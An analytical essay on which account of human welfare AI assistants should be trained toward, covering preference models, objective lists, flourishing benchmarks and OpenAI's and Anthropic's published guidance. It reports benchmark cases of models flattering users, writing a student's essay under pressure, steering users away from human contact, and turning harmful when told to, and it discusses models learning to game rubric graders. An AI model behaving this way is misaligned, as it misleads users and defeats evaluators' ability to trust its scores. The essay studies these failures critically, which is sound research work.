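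Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that people's motivations include ideals about what kind of person to be. If Dana would like to be a more patient sister, a more patient adviser's advice reflects something she already cares about, even if she isn't being patient tonight. This reply seems right, but it doesn't apply to someone who has no such ideal.

Dana is still the same person after she learns that her sister has lost her job. She can consider the news and see whether it changes what she wants, so there is no need to argue about whose wants have authority. Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisers wanted for them. When only one fact is missing, we can find out by telling them that fact.

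### If wanting makes things good, why correct it?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) questions even small corrections to what people want. Sobel reports that its central comparison is with a watch. We have reason to check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a better watch tracks it more reliably. If the watch's reading determined the time, the watch could not be wrong. Similarly, if Dana's wants make things good for her, it is unclear how they could need correction. If they need correction because they sometimes miss what is good for her, then her good seems to be independent of her wants, and we have given up the view that her wants determine it.

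A defender could answer that correcting people's wants leads to more plausible conclusions about their welfare. Enoch replies that many theories could be made to give plausible conclusions, so a theory needs some further reason in its favour. Sobel doubts that anyone adopted the account just to get familiar answers, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want that another theory would have suited that purpose better.

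Sobel's own defence is that information shows people what an option is really like. To find your favourite flavour of ice cream, you might clean your palate between tastings and vary the order, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't count against whichever flavour came first. These precautions help you respond to the ice cream itself without assuming which flavour is best. Similarly, Dana may want A because she expects it to lead to an apology from her sister. If it won't, learning this lets her respond to what A would actually bring.

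This is a good answer for information, though Enoch replied to it in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. It less clearly justifies Harsanyi's demand for calm. Anger may distort Dana's picture of what will happen, in which case calming down helps her see her options. But she might see them accurately and still prefer to send the message because she is angry. Discounting that preference because calm people choose better assumes a standard for choosing well that doesn't come from what Dana wants.

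Enoch allows one way out, which is to admit that the account revises our ordinary idea of value instead of describing it. Sobel says that Brandt and Railton offered their theories in roughly that spirit. An AI company could likewise adopt informed preference as a workable standard without claiming to have discovered what welfare is, but it would then have to defend the choice.

### The rational person inside the mistaken one

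Behavioural economics has a version of this account. When people choose inconsistently, many behavioural economists treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method depends on the idea of a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that we have no reason to believe such an agent exists.

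In an experiment on coffee mugs, some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation was $3.12. Others received a mug first and said what they would sell it back for, and their median was $7.12. Both groups faced the same choice of leaving with a mug or with money, so the difference looks irrational. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

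To test whether better reasoning would settle such cases, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also has perfect self-control and vast intelligence, and knows every published fact. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do. If these facts don't determine which is better for him overall, he makes no error by picking the more prominent one, just as Joe does. So we can't tell from his choice which one Joe really prefers.

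The statistician Leonard Savage once corrected himself when considering two pairs of gambles, in which a randomly drawn ticket, numbered 1 to 100, decided the prize.

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Like many people, Savage first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. But tickets 12–100 pay the same for both gambles in each pair, so under his own theory they should not affect his choice. On tickets 1–11 the two pairs are identical, so to be consistent he had to choose either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. He switched from 4 to 3, but keeping 4 and switching from 1 to 2 would have fit the theory equally well.

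Dana's assistant could face the same difficulty. Suppose she welcomes advice when it opens with sympathy but rejects the same advice when the criticism comes first. Both reactions may reflect her own preferences, and she might not consider either one a mistake even if she were more intelligent or better informed.

Fumagalli replies that the informed-preference account doesn't need an inner agent. We can check whether someone's preferences are consistent and rest on accurate information without a theory of the process that produced them. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, similarly argues that rationality can be a matter of how preferences fit together. Fumagalli also points to experiments in which people who made circular choices were willing to revise them once they saw the problem, so economists don't always impose the demand for consistency from outside.

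The economist Douglas Bernheim's approach, which Fumagalli defends, is more cautious. If someone's choice between two options changes with how they are presented, and no demonstrable mistake explains the change, we leave open which option is better for that person. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. For example, people sometimes pick an energy tariff that charges them more for exactly the same electricity, and hardly anyone would say they do so because they prefer to pay more.

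Their critique is persuasive against the idea that everyone has a complete hidden ranking that an expert could uncover. It largely doesn't undermine modest correction, provided we accept that people's preferences have gaps. Those gaps are hard to respect with a preference model, because it scores every reply and so ranks any two replies with different scores, even when the user has no settled preference between them.

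### Predicting what a user would endorse

To train on informed preferences, a developer would score each reply by how likely the user would be to endorse it after learning the relevant facts. An assistant can often avoid that prediction. If it knows about the sister's job, it can tell Dana and let her decide, although a selection of true facts can mislead her as much as a false statement. Prediction is necessary when the relevant fact is still in the future, like her sister's reaction, or when the user couldn't take it in. Developers also need it when they have to score thousands of replies and can't go back to the users. Collecting more reflective judgements from real people would help, but a model would still have to extend them to new cases.

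Inferring informed preferences from people's choices requires assumptions about which mistakes people make. AI researchers commonly assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. Under that assumption, the gap between two scores in the formula behind preference models represents k times the difference in how much people value the two replies, where k measures how reliably they choose what they value. Dana's 70–30 split puts this product at about 0.85. That fits people who value A more by 0.85, with k = 1. It fits equally well with people who value B more by 0.85, with k = −1, meaning they systematically choose what they value less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe work showing that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out such absurd-sounding possibilities.

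A more realistic rival explanation leads to the same problem. If k stays at 1 and people value B more by 0.40, but the pleasure of being told they are right adds 1.25 in favour of A, the total is again 0.85 in favour of A. From the same clicks, a developer who treats flattery as a bias will conclude that these people really want B, while one who treats it as something people enjoy will conclude that they want A.

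The prediction also has to be quite accurate to be worth using. In Dana's example, the verdicts a month later can stand in for informed preferences. If exactly 30 of the 100 people changed their minds, all from A to B, then the 70 others had already chosen on the day what they preferred later. Giving everybody B, the majority's later choice, matches the later verdict for only 60. A model predicting each person's later verdict would need to be right more than 70% of the time to do better than letting people choose for themselves. The required accuracy changes if mistakes in one direction do much more harm than mistakes in the other, but then somebody has to measure the harm.

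Dana could rarely tell whether the model was right. If it predicts that she would prefer B with more information, her disagreement proves little, because the prediction is about a better-informed Dana. The model could be wrong about her for years without her being able to show it. Asking her to reflect doesn't fully solve this. Railton points out that reflection alone tends to change our preferences, so a month of well-chosen questions might itself give Dana the preference that the model predicted.

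*CLASH* (2025) tests a related ability by having language models judge high-stakes dilemmas from the perspectives of characters with different values. The models write out their reasoning, then answer questions about whether a character would be torn over a decision or uncomfortable with it. Other questions test whether they can follow a change in the character's values. The models did poorly at predicting ambivalence. On one set of questions about shifting values, five models that answered without an extended "thinking" mode scored between 16 and 53 percentage points lower on characters' current values than on their previous ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 96.2% on previous values and 42.8% on current ones.

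Those five models are far behind today's best assistants, so the scores don't show what is now possible. The type of error still matters, because a model that keeps relying on a person's earlier values will miss the changes of mind that the informed-preference account depends on. *CLASH* also differs from an assistant's task because it describes its characters' values, while Dana has typed only a few angry sentences about her sister.

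A more direct test would ask real people to choose between two replies, give them a missing fact and some time, and ask them again. The model would have to predict the second answer from the first choice and the conversation, and do better than assuming that nobody changes their mind. Researchers could use this test to measure how well the model predicts the effects of a modest correction, but not a radical one, because they would have no fully informed person to ask.

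## Could a list of what is good for people serve as the target?

A developer who can't predict what a better-informed Dana would want could ask the simpler question of whether a reply helps her with things that are good for people in general, such as close relationships and knowledge. On objective-list accounts of welfare, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. The developer could use the same list for every user, and a person or a model could grade each reply against it.

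### What the lists contain

Philosophers have proposed lists of different lengths:

- John Finnis, a legal philosopher, listed seven basic goods in 1980: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness (thinking well about how to live) and religion.
- James Griffin's list, from 1986, has accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relationships, and the freedom and basic means to direct one's own life.
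- Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with other people; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment.
- Brad Hooker describes a list of pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy.
- Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue.

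All five lists include friendship or something close to it. Nussbaum offers hers mainly as a standard for what societies owe their members, and the items on it are opportunities. Someone who fasts by choice, for example, still has the capability to eat well. By that standard, an assistant would serve Dana well if it left her able to make up with her sister, even if she decided not to.

The main reason to accept a list is that some lives seem poor even though the person is content and has what they want. On the account Hooker describes, a life full of pleasure and satisfied desires could still be low in quality because it lacks the other goods. Anyone whose list includes friendship can say that the lonely man who wants only his chatbot has a sad life because he has no friends.

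Lists also fit the way we usually explain our wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* follows Aristotle in saying that we want to write a great novel because we think it would be a good thing to do, rather than thinking it good because it would satisfy a desire. Dana presumably wants to stay close to her sister for the same kind of reason.

A list can look arbitrary, as if its author had just picked favourites. Fletcher replies that every explanation stops somewhere, and that a hedonist would also struggle to say why pleasure is good for us. He suggests testing a list by imagining two people whose lives contain the same goods, then adding something to one of them. If that life now seems better, the addition may belong on the list, or it may be a good we have already counted under another name. His example is knowledge, which might benefit people only when they achieve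 an aim of finding something out or exercise an intellectual virtue.

Whether knowledge is on the list affects how we judge an assistant that writes a student's essay. If it is, the student has missed out on something good. If it isn't, we first have to ask whether the student was trying to learn anything.

### Pleasure as a list of one

Fletcher argues that hedonism, though it looks like a rival to these accounts, is a list with one item. An ascetic might avoid pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. If he feels some anyway, a hedonist has to say that it was good for him, whatever he thinks about it. So a hedonist also holds that something can be good for people who don't want it.

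Jeremy Bentham, the best-known hedonist, measured pleasure by how long it lasts as well as how intense it is, so an assistant can't measure it just by asking people how they feel at the end of a conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reply A lifts Dana's mood by 2 points on a ten-point scale for three hours, a gain of 6 point-hours. It also strains her relationship with her sister, which lowers her mood by 0.1 points for 16 waking hours a day for 30 days. That is a loss of 0.1 × 16 × 30 = 48 point-hours, eight times the gain. If we asked Dana how she felt straight after the chat, we would learn only about the gain, and she might never notice a drop of a tenth of a point.

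The trials give some support to this worry. In the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, differences in how people felt right after a conversation did not carry over to their mood or well-being weeks later.

The standard objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life while you believed they were real. Many people say they would refuse to plug in because they want, for example, to write a novel, not just feel as if they had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hedonist's best reply is that our attachment to real activities may be justified by the pleasure it brings. People who consciously chase pleasure find it hard to lose themselves in a book or a game, so they get less of it. If that's right, a hedonist developer might do better to reward replies that help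 people with friendships and projects than to reward good moods, and could end up with much the same list as developers who reject hedonism.

### Goods that a person doesn't care about

The main objection to lists, which comes from Railton, is that they can count something as good for a person even if it never engages her. For example, a list that includes aesthetic experience seems to imply that poetry is good for Dana even though she will never enjoy it.

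Fletcher accepts that this is a serious problem for some lists, such as one on which people do well just by filling a certain social role, even if they hate it. But he chose his own six goods so that each involves caring about something. You can't have a friend you feel nothing for, and an achievement has to be something you were aiming at. An assistant that persuaded Dana to sit through dinners with people she dislikes would not give her friendship.

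Others have built the condition into the theory. On a hybrid account, welfare is caring about what is worth caring about, so a good on the list benefits people only if they want or enjoy it. Parfit suggested a view of this kind. On this view, poetry doesn't benefit Dana, and the man who counts blades of grass, however keen he is, gains little because the counting isn't worth much.

We can illustrate the idea by multiplying how worthwhile something is by how much the person cares about it, though a hybrid theorist needn't accept that formula. Suppose that, out of 10, friendship is worth 9 and chatting to an assistant is worth 1. On the same scale, the lonely man's concern for friendship is 0 and his concern for his chatbot is 9. Friendship would bring him 9 × 0 = 0 and the chatbot would bring him 1 × 9 = 9, so for now he is right to prefer the chatbot. If his concern for friendship rose even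 to 5, it would bring him 9 × 5 = 45.

So the hybrid account has drawbacks, even though it answers Railton. It can still explain why the man's life is poor, but it no longer implies that friends would do him any good as he is now. It also gives an assistant a reason to change what he wants, which is risky for the reasons that Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories showed. And a developer who accepts it must measure both what is worthwhile and what this user cares about, and would still need preference data for the second.

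### From a list to a reward

To train on a list, developers first turn each item into rubric criteria that a grader can check by reading a reply. For example, "close relationships" is too vague to grade, so they might replace it with "invites the user to consider how the other person may see it." A person or a judging model then grades the replies, and developers combine each reply's grades into one number. They use this number as the reward, in place of a preference model's score or alongside it.

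Writing the criteria takes most of the judgement. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft criteria from research and older tests. Experts on the team then revised, merged or removed these criteria. For learning, a model does well if it helps a student reason towards an answer and badly if it does the task without teaching anything. The researchers use the criteria to test models, but they suggest that developers could also use the failures in training.

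Combining the grades is the harder step. Suppose a grader marks Dana's two replies out of 10 on three items. These scores are invented.

| | Relationships | Understanding | Feeling supported | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| Reply B | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6.3 | 5.4 |

With equal weights, training favours B. If feeling supported gets more than about 53% of the total weight, and relationships and understanding share the rest equally, training favours A. Only the weights have changed; the list, the replies and the marks are the same.

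The list doesn't supply these weights. Fletcher says he makes no claim about the relative importance of the items on his list, or about whether a good life needs a minimum amount of any of them. If a developer set the weights using data on how strongly each good predicts people's satisfaction with their lives, that would reduce the list to one item again, because it would treat life satisfaction as the thing that really matters and the other goods as means to it.

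Developers can also set weights without noticing, by writing more criteria for some goods than for others. A rubric with separate lines for warmth, empathy and encouragement rewards much the same quality three times. In *HeartBench* (2025), a test of human-like emotional and social skill, the researchers deliberately gave over half of their 2,818 criteria to personality and emotion, to reflect the skills of professional counsellors. That weighting may be sensible for a test of counselling, but it would be a contentious way to define a good life.

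### An agenda for positive alignment

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, makes the fullest case for training towards flourishing. It argues that most AI safety work focuses on what models should avoid, much as psychologists once mainly studied mental illness. A model can obey every prohibition and still flatter people or do their thinking for them. The researchers want developers to build systems that actively support human and ecological flourishing while remaining safe, and to give users and communities a say in what flourishing means.

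Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. It proposes, among other things, reward models that score qualities such as honesty and helpfulness separately, training data collected from the same people over long periods, and models that can resist a user's short-term wishes when these conflict with the user's stated long-term goals.

Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose between theories of welfare. They suggest that the theories support one another, because virtue helps people achieve meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. This may often be true over a lifetime, but it's little help in judging a single reply that makes Dana happier tonight and damages her relationship with her sister. They recognise the difficulty when they discuss training against written principles. If two principles conflict, they say, the judging model becomes a "black-box moral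 arbiter", and nobody knows how it resolves the conflict.

### Scoring models on flourishing

Several groups have turned lists into tests. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh et al., 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, written for Gloo, a company that works with organisations "committed to human flourishing". The benchmark has 1,229 questions on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have a correct answer. For the rest, judging models act as experts in each dimension and mark the reply on every dimension they judge relevant, so a model might lose marks on character for its advice about money. The best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100, and the researchers judged none acceptable on all seven dimensions.

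They combine the seven scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the seventh root. With this method, a model can't easily make up for a very low score with high ones elsewhere. In Dana's example, a geometric mean with equal weights gives A 3.8 and B 6.3, so A's neglect of her sister lowers its score more than it did in the ordinary average. But the method still needs weights. With the weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, A still scores higher than B, 6.9 to 5.3.

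A geometric mean also makes the choice of items on the list matter more. The dimensions other than faith come from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who regards religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a part of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith, citing research by the Barna Group, an organisation that studies faith and culture. A model that scored 80 on the other six dimensions and 20 on faith would score 66 overall, compared with 80 if faith were left out. Finnis would have included religion too, but most of the other lists omit it.

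HumaneBench, a test from the group Building Humane Technology, scores replies from −1 to 1 on eight principles. ForkLog reports that all 15 models tested scored higher when told to prioritise human well-being, by an average of 16%. When told to ignore humane principles, 10 of the 15 switched to harmful behaviour. According to Built In, only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving well under that instruction.

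ImpactBench, published in October 2026, is much larger, with 809 criteria drawn from 26 benchmarks, including HumaneBench and the Flourishing AI Benchmark. A language model plays a teenager or an adult in a conversation of up to six turns, often pressing the tested model to misbehave, and another model judges the transcript. Across ten models and 48,540 conversations, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the models showed good behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it and avoided bad behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for that.

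The results varied a lot between goods. Models showed the desired behaviour 79.1% of the time on mental and emotional health, but only 45.9% of the time on learning and skill development. In learning, they avoided undesirable behaviour, such as doing the student's work, just 16.3% of the time. Reply A's marks were similar, high for support and low for understanding.

In one conversation, a simulated user felt unheard because her sister had responded to a complaint about work with unwanted advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first said that its replies were different from human understanding. When the user pressed the comparison, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". The user may well have liked that reply, but a grader whose list of what is good for people includes relationships should mark it down.

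The results also depend on how the criteria are weighted. ImpactBench's main figures count every conversation equally, so a source benchmark with more criteria has more influence. One list of harms from Stanford supplies 109 of the 349 criteria for undesirable behaviour, while a benchmark on emotional dependence supplies 12. When the researchers gave each source benchmark equal weight, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from second to fourth of the ten models at avoiding undesirable behaviour, behind Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6. GPT-5.6 Terra stayed first, and the weakest models stayed near the bottom. Reasonable people who prefer different weights could therefore agree on which models do badly but disagree on which of the better ones to choose.

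These scores come from staged conversations, so the failure rates don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the models tested, which may have biased the results. On the four criteria that several outside experts marked, the judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases. But two experts gave the same verdict only 44.4% to 73.3% of the time, depending on the criterion, and they agreed least on whether a model had helped someone learn. If experts can't agree on whether a reply helped someone learn, a reward for doing so will partly reflect which expert the judging model happens to resemble.

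### Who writes the list

A company that pays for a rubric has some influence over its contents. Mpathic, a firm that leading AI labs pay to improve how their models handle high-risk conversations, also publishes a mental health benchmark. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that licensed clinicians write the test scenarios, so the firm has relevant expertise as well as a commercial interest. AI companies also write their own principles for their assistants. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues try to spread the work by inviting outside experts to submit criteria with supporting evidence, and by publishing the criteria and transcripts so that others can dispute them.

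Opening up the process doesn't make people agree. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast the Confucian emphasis on harmony and obligation, the Buddhist aim of freedom from craving, and the existentialist idea that people must decide for themselves how to live. A Confucian grader might care most about what Dana owes her sister, a Buddhist might reward a reply that weakened her wish to be proved right, and an existentialist might mainly want her to make up her own mind.

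But the Global Flourishing Study, which follows about 200,000 people in 22 countries, has found both widely shared patterns, such as the importance of social connection, and trade-offs that differ from place to place. This suggests that people in different cultures may agree more easily on what belongs on a list than on how much each item should count.

Letting users set the weights would avoid imposing one culture's answer on everyone. Dana could decide, before any quarrel, that she wants relationships to count for more than comfort. That choice would be closer to what Parfit called a global preference than a click on a reply she has just read would be. But it would still be a preference, so the list alone would no longer determine what is good for her. Many people would probably never change the settings, and the company would still have to choose the weights for them.

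### Sounding caring

A grader can mark only what appears in the conversation, so training may teach an assistant to write whatever earns good marks, whether or not it helps the user. Suppose reply A still tells Dana that she is right, but now adds that her sister may be hurting too and that there are always two sides. An inattentive grader might raise A's marks for relationships from 2 to 5 and for understanding from 3 to 6. With equal weights, A would average 6.7 and beat B's 6.3, even though its advice to Dana had not changed.

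Some of ImpactBench's conversations show this gap between form and substance, although they don't show that training on rubrics caused it. When a simulated student with a deadline asked for help with a psychology paper, Claude Sonnet 5 first asked for the student's own ideas. When pressed, it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in". Later, it refused to invent citations. It could have scored well on a rubric that rewarded both asking for the student's ideas and respecting academic integrity, even though the student had done none of the thinking.

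Some criteria can make the problem worse, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with ones that stressed supportiveness and empathy. Grading the whole conversation helps, as does including criteria against harmful behaviour, which an assistant can't meet just by adding a kind sentence. But a model trained against a fixed grader for long enough may still learn to give replies that score well without helping anyone.

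Checking what happens to the user is more reliable. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that a model can pass their tests of support for independence without making anyone more independent. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest measuring whether people feel more capable and in control after using an assistant, and whether they can later do the task by themselves. Users can misjudge their own abilities, so an assistant could raise the first measure by flattering them. The second would be much harder to raise that way, because a student, for example, would have to write the next essay alone.

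## What do AI companies say their assistants should aim at?

A company that trains an AI assistant has to decide whether the assistant should leave a student able to write the next essay alone. Companies have begun to publish such decisions, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in Claude's constitution. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that leading developers around the world now describe how they intend their models to behave but have little independent guidance on how to write these documents.

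Neither company adopts any of the philosophers' accounts of welfare by name, but we can infer which account each is closest to from how it wants its assistant to act when what a user wants now conflicts with what they may want later.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published the current Spec on 29 October 2026. In OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that its models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. It therefore organised the Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises:

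- Faithfulness to human intent: understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. OpenAI calls this the foundation.
- Harm minimisation: respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of foreseeable consequences.
- Honesty and transparency: being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure of.
- Human agency: strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.
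- Care: attending to the circumstances of those affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on.

In the passage that bears most directly on welfare (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*), OpenAI rejects a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" because it would fail people in cases they hadn't anticipated. It also rejects a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants, because that would substitute the model's judgement for the person's. OpenAI says GPT (its new name for the model in the Spec) should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately.

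OpenAI gives an example similar to Dana's, in which a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. GPT can mention this and help the user think it over. But it shouldn't act as if the user had already changed their mind just because it predicts they will have second thoughts.

OpenAI's position is closest to the modest version of the informed-preference account. It wants GPT to consider what Dana would want if she had a few more facts and a bit more time, not what an all-knowing Dana-Plus would want. GPT should use this only to choose what to bring up, and then defer to what Dana actually wants. If she considers everything and still sends the message because of some mistake she can't see, a philosopher who holds the informed-preference account would say she has chosen badly for herself, but OpenAI would still leave the choice to her.

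OpenAI still has to predict Dana's wishes even when it leaves the choice to her. GPT can't mention everything, so it has to predict which considerations would matter to her, and OpenAI has to reward some predictions over others in training. A wrong prediction does less damage here, though, because Dana can ignore the suggestion.

The same approach covers choices that seem likely to harm only the user. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's position as saying that the AI should warn people about a foolish mistake and then let them make it. If a user wants to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, the assistant should presumably explain the risk and then help with the business plan. The approach has limits. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's examples of harmful instructions included requests for ways to hurt oneself, and OpenAI has extra safeguards for users under 18.

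Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that GPT should not be sycophantic, meaning that it should not shape its answers to please the user. It should be objective by default, but may argue for one side if a user asks. How firmly this default holds depends on OpenAI's chain of command, which ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a user's way of writing can change the model's tone, but only an explicit instruction from the user can change its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity. If Dana is plainly hoping for agreement, GPT may be gentler with her, but it should not change its verdict on the message.

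That is a sensible place to draw the line, since endorsement, not a warm tone, made participants in Cheng and colleagues' study surer that they were right. But endorsement and warmth often occur together in training data, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that stored information about a user can also increase undeserved agreement. Under OpenAI's new guidance, GPT should use memories and past conversations without overgeneralising from them. This addresses a real problem, but it also encourages GPT to rely more on the kind of information that caused it.

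### What changed after October 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". Its first general principle was to give users as much help and freedom as safety allowed. It also wanted context alone to be enough to override as many instructions as possible, partly to avoid paternalism. Taken by themselves, those principles are close to the view that an assistant should give people what they ask for unless it does serious harm.

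The 2026 version puts more weight on understanding what lies behind a request. It adds guidance on context, human oversight, social norms and support for people's own choices. Most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

The change is smaller than the new headings make it look. In February 2025, OpenAI was already telling its models that they might politely push back when a request went against the user's best interests. OpenAI also introduced some of the differences in revisions between the two versions. Its *Model release notes* list a revision in December 2025, and a later edition of the notes describes one in August 2026 that clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

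OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), style should now depend more on what users prefer. OpenAI cut two sections that told the model to love humanity and to be curious, though Mowshowitz says some of their content remains. Mowshowitz thinks downplaying them was a mistake, and objects that loving humanity isn't a style. The objection has some force for a user like Dana. An assistant could follow norms and do reliable work without caring how things turn out for her, and it is hard to write a rule for every situation in which someone who cared would notice a problem.

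### Examples with easy answers

A principle such as supporting someone's agency is vague without examples, so OpenAI includes sample requests with good and bad replies. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply supplies a plan, and the bad one first insists on discussing the ethics. OpenAI said in March 2026 that its examples were often hard cases, close to the point where the right answer changes.

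Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that in many of the examples added in October, several reasons each suffice for the same answer, so neither a model nor a reader learns what to do when the reasons conflict.

The angry email arguably has this weakness too. Many people do regret such emails, and waiting until morning usually does little harm, so intent, agency and care all favour suggesting the wait. But suppose Dana has already waited, knows how much the message will hurt, and asks GPT to make it more cutting. Her intent is clear and the decision is hers, but care for her sister counts against helping. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest. Suggesting once that the user think about it is helpful. By the twentieth evening the suggestion is nagging, but saying nothing lets the user keep avoiding the question. The five values don't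 settle either case, and we would learn much more about what OpenAI believes is good for people from an example that did.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, tells Claude to interpret a person's immediate desires neither too literally nor too liberally, and to look for the deeper goals behind them. It also tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to give weight to their long-term flourishing. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules for action, and thinks the October revision widened the contrast.

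Anthropic doesn't want Claude to flatter people or encourage them to use it more than is good for them. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because the friend adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to. Anthropic considers relying on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, there is no harm in Claude writing code for someone who doesn't want to learn to write it, but the case is different if that person has said they want to get better at programming. Claude can also give people emotional support while showing that it cares about their having other people to turn to.

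The test of what someone would endorse on reflection belongs to the informed-preference account. But Anthropic also asks Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. It counts flattery, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and honesty, encouraging real connection and supporting personal growth as signs of care. That amounts to a short objective list of what is good for people, although Anthropic also describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. Of the two companies, Anthropic therefore goes further towards saying what a good life contains.

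The two standards can conflict. The lonely man who wants only his chatbot might endorse that arrangement however long he reflected on it. The first standard would then permit it, while the second would count against it. Anthropic does not say how to weigh the two standards and relies on Claude's judgement. Laukkonen and colleagues worried about a similar situation, in which a model settles conflicts between principles and nobody knows how. Anthropic does say, however, that if an activity is legal and puts only the user at risk, Claude should generally err on the side of the user's autonomy.

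OpenAI's 2025 Spec also had a section on respecting real-world ties, which discouraged the model from contributing to isolation or emotional reliance on itself. The companies differ on this point only in emphasis.

### Dana's request under both documents

In Reply A, the assistant just tells Dana she is right, which fails both companies' standards unless her message is fair. Reply B does better because it gets her to think before she sends anything.

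However, B doesn't quite match what either company describes, because it doesn't answer Dana's question. An assistant that was faithful to her intent, or attentive to her immediate desires, would give an honest opinion as well. It might say that her complaint sounds reasonable from what she has written, that the last paragraph reads as an attack, and that it hasn't heard her sister's account. If Dana then decided to send the message unchanged, both companies would want the assistant to accept that.

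Under both documents, an assistant should also care about Dana's sister. OpenAI's idea of care covers everyone affected, and Anthropic wants Claude to care about the people its actions affect as well as those it talks to. In Gabriel's terms, this goes beyond Dana's interests to values. An assistant could tell Dana that the last paragraph is cruel even if sending it would not harm her.

The documents diverge more if Dana writes, "I don't care whether it's fair, just tell me I'm right." The Spec places truthfulness and objectivity at a level where users can explicitly override the defaults, so GPT could tell her she's right. Anthropic asks Claude not to tell even white lies, so Claude shouldn't say it agrees with her unless it sincerely does. It could still sympathise with her, or write the best case for her side if both of them understood that this was an exercise. The practical difference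 may be slight, since Dana would know either way that she had asked for the praise.

The difference could be larger if she came back every evening with another grievance. Anthropic's remarks on reliance give Claude a reason to ask whether she has anyone else to talk to, while OpenAI's emphasis on agency gives GPT a reason to help her make her own judgements about her sister. An assistant could promote one of these goods and neglect the other.

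### Other companies, and the interest in returning users

Other companies' statements are also compatible with several accounts of welfare. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app aim for it to be as helpful as possible while avoiding real-world harm or offence, but this aim doesn't specify what counts as help. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 of giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them achieve their goals and become the person they aspire to be. This appeals to people's own ideals, so it is closer to Parfit's global preferences than to the preference someone shows by clicking on a reply.

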